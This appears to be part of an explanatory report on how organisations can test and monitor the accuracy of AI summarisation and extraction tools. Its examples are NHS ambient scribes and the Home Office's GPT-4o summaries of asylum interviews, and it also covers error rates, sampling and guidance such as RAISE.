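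A better use of agreement is to send a person the answers on which the models disagree. If that person settled all 49 correctly, the share of correct answers would rise to about 95%, and only an eighth of all answers would need checking. The person would not see the errors that the models shared. Where the models agreed from the start, precision was close to 100% and recall was 92%, so most of the remaining errors were facts that both models had missed.

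For a first search, the evaluator can instead keep anything that either model reports. Gong and colleagues report that, in screening, including every study flagged by any model found more of the relevant studies but also let in more irrelevant ones.

### Guidance for systematic reviews and AI scribes

The main guidance for evidence synthesis is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which Cochrane and three partner organisations endorsed in 2025. Under RAISE, a review team remains responsible for the finished work, including the decision to use AI, and should justify and report that use. The team still has to choose its own minimum precision and recall for each field. Published studies may not help much with this choice, because Schmidt and colleagues found that reporting of results, especially figures such as recall, got worse with the arrival of language models.

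In version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells buyers of AI scribes to clarify the supplier's evidence on "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions", including validation by prospective users such as clinicians. This covers both wrong and missed facts, but the guidance leaves buyers to define their own accuracy measures, so a supplier could provide both rates without having to meet a minimum standard for either. NHS England issued version 3 in July 2026, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

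Suppliers on NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A listing is therefore not evidence that a product has passed an accuracy test. All assurance is left to the local NHS organisation. NHS England has promised guidance on evaluation and monitoring, to be published during 2026 and 2027.

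The need for an acceptance standard is already apparent. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses GPT-4o to summarise interviews with people seeking asylum. The ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from 2024, in which specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information.

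The 9% figure combines omissions and false statements, which an acceptance standard needs to separate. The developers might need a more specific prompt if most of the rejected summaries had left something out, while a source check might help more if most contained false statements. When an MP later asked for error rates, the responsible minister repeated the combined 9% in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026).

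The evaluation found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions. But caseworkers received only summaries that had passed inspection, so this finding can't show how flawed ones would affect decisions. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users, about six of the 26 people who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that specialists have checked 203 summaries since caseworkers across the country began using the tool in April 2026, and that 45 (22%) failed. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A specialist could still call a summary with a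 large gap "not useful", but a fluent summary that left out one decisive event, such as an arrest, might pass.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, criticises the Home Office because the failure rate is higher than in the pilot and because specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. Both points are weaker than they sound. The pilot's 9% doesn't appear to include summaries that were accurate and complete but not useful, so the two rates may reflect different standards. The 0.3% is based on an estimated 70,000 cases, and the precision of a measured failure rate depends far more on the number of summaries checked than on their share of the total. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, which is worrying even without the comparison to the pilot. Even on a second review, 30 summaries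 (15% of the sample) failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to prevent harm from these errors. In another written answer, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the source. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made comparing the two slower.

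Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, because the 23 minutes saved per case had been spent reviewing transcripts. This is plausible, although a good summary could also help someone read the transcript faster. Evaluators could settle the question in a trial by planting errors and omissions in summaries and counting how many the caseworkers correct.

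### Monitoring after release

A system that passed its test can get worse when the supplier changes the model or when documents start arriving in a new format. Repeating the test on the same documents will show the effect of a model change but not of a new format, so the organisation also needs to test fresh samples from current work.

Voluntary error reports are too few to replace sampling. Illingworth found that the Home Office's feedback inbox received seven reports in four months. Even if caseworkers had received only a tenth of the estimated 70,000 summaries, a 22% failure rate would mean more than 1,500 bad ones. NHS England tells hospitals to audit notes regularly and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which is a sensible rule for any buyer.

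Each month, staff should estimate precision from a sample of the reported facts and recall from a sample of the text that the system left out. Both samples should again draw more heavily on rare, dangerous fact types.

The organisation should decide in advance which result will trigger action. Suppose staff read 50 random records in full each month, choose one true fact from each and count how many the system missed. If four or more misses trigger an investigation, a system with 98% recall would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If recall fell to 90%, the check would detect the drop in about 75% of months. The organisation could then stop using the system for the affected fact type until it passes the original test again.

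Where experts edit drafts, staff should also sample the signed versions. Comparing each draft with its signed version shows how many wrong facts and omissions the experts corrected, and which new ones they introduced. If they correct fewer errors than expected when the acceptance standard was set, the minimums for the draft are too low, even if the system hasn't changed.
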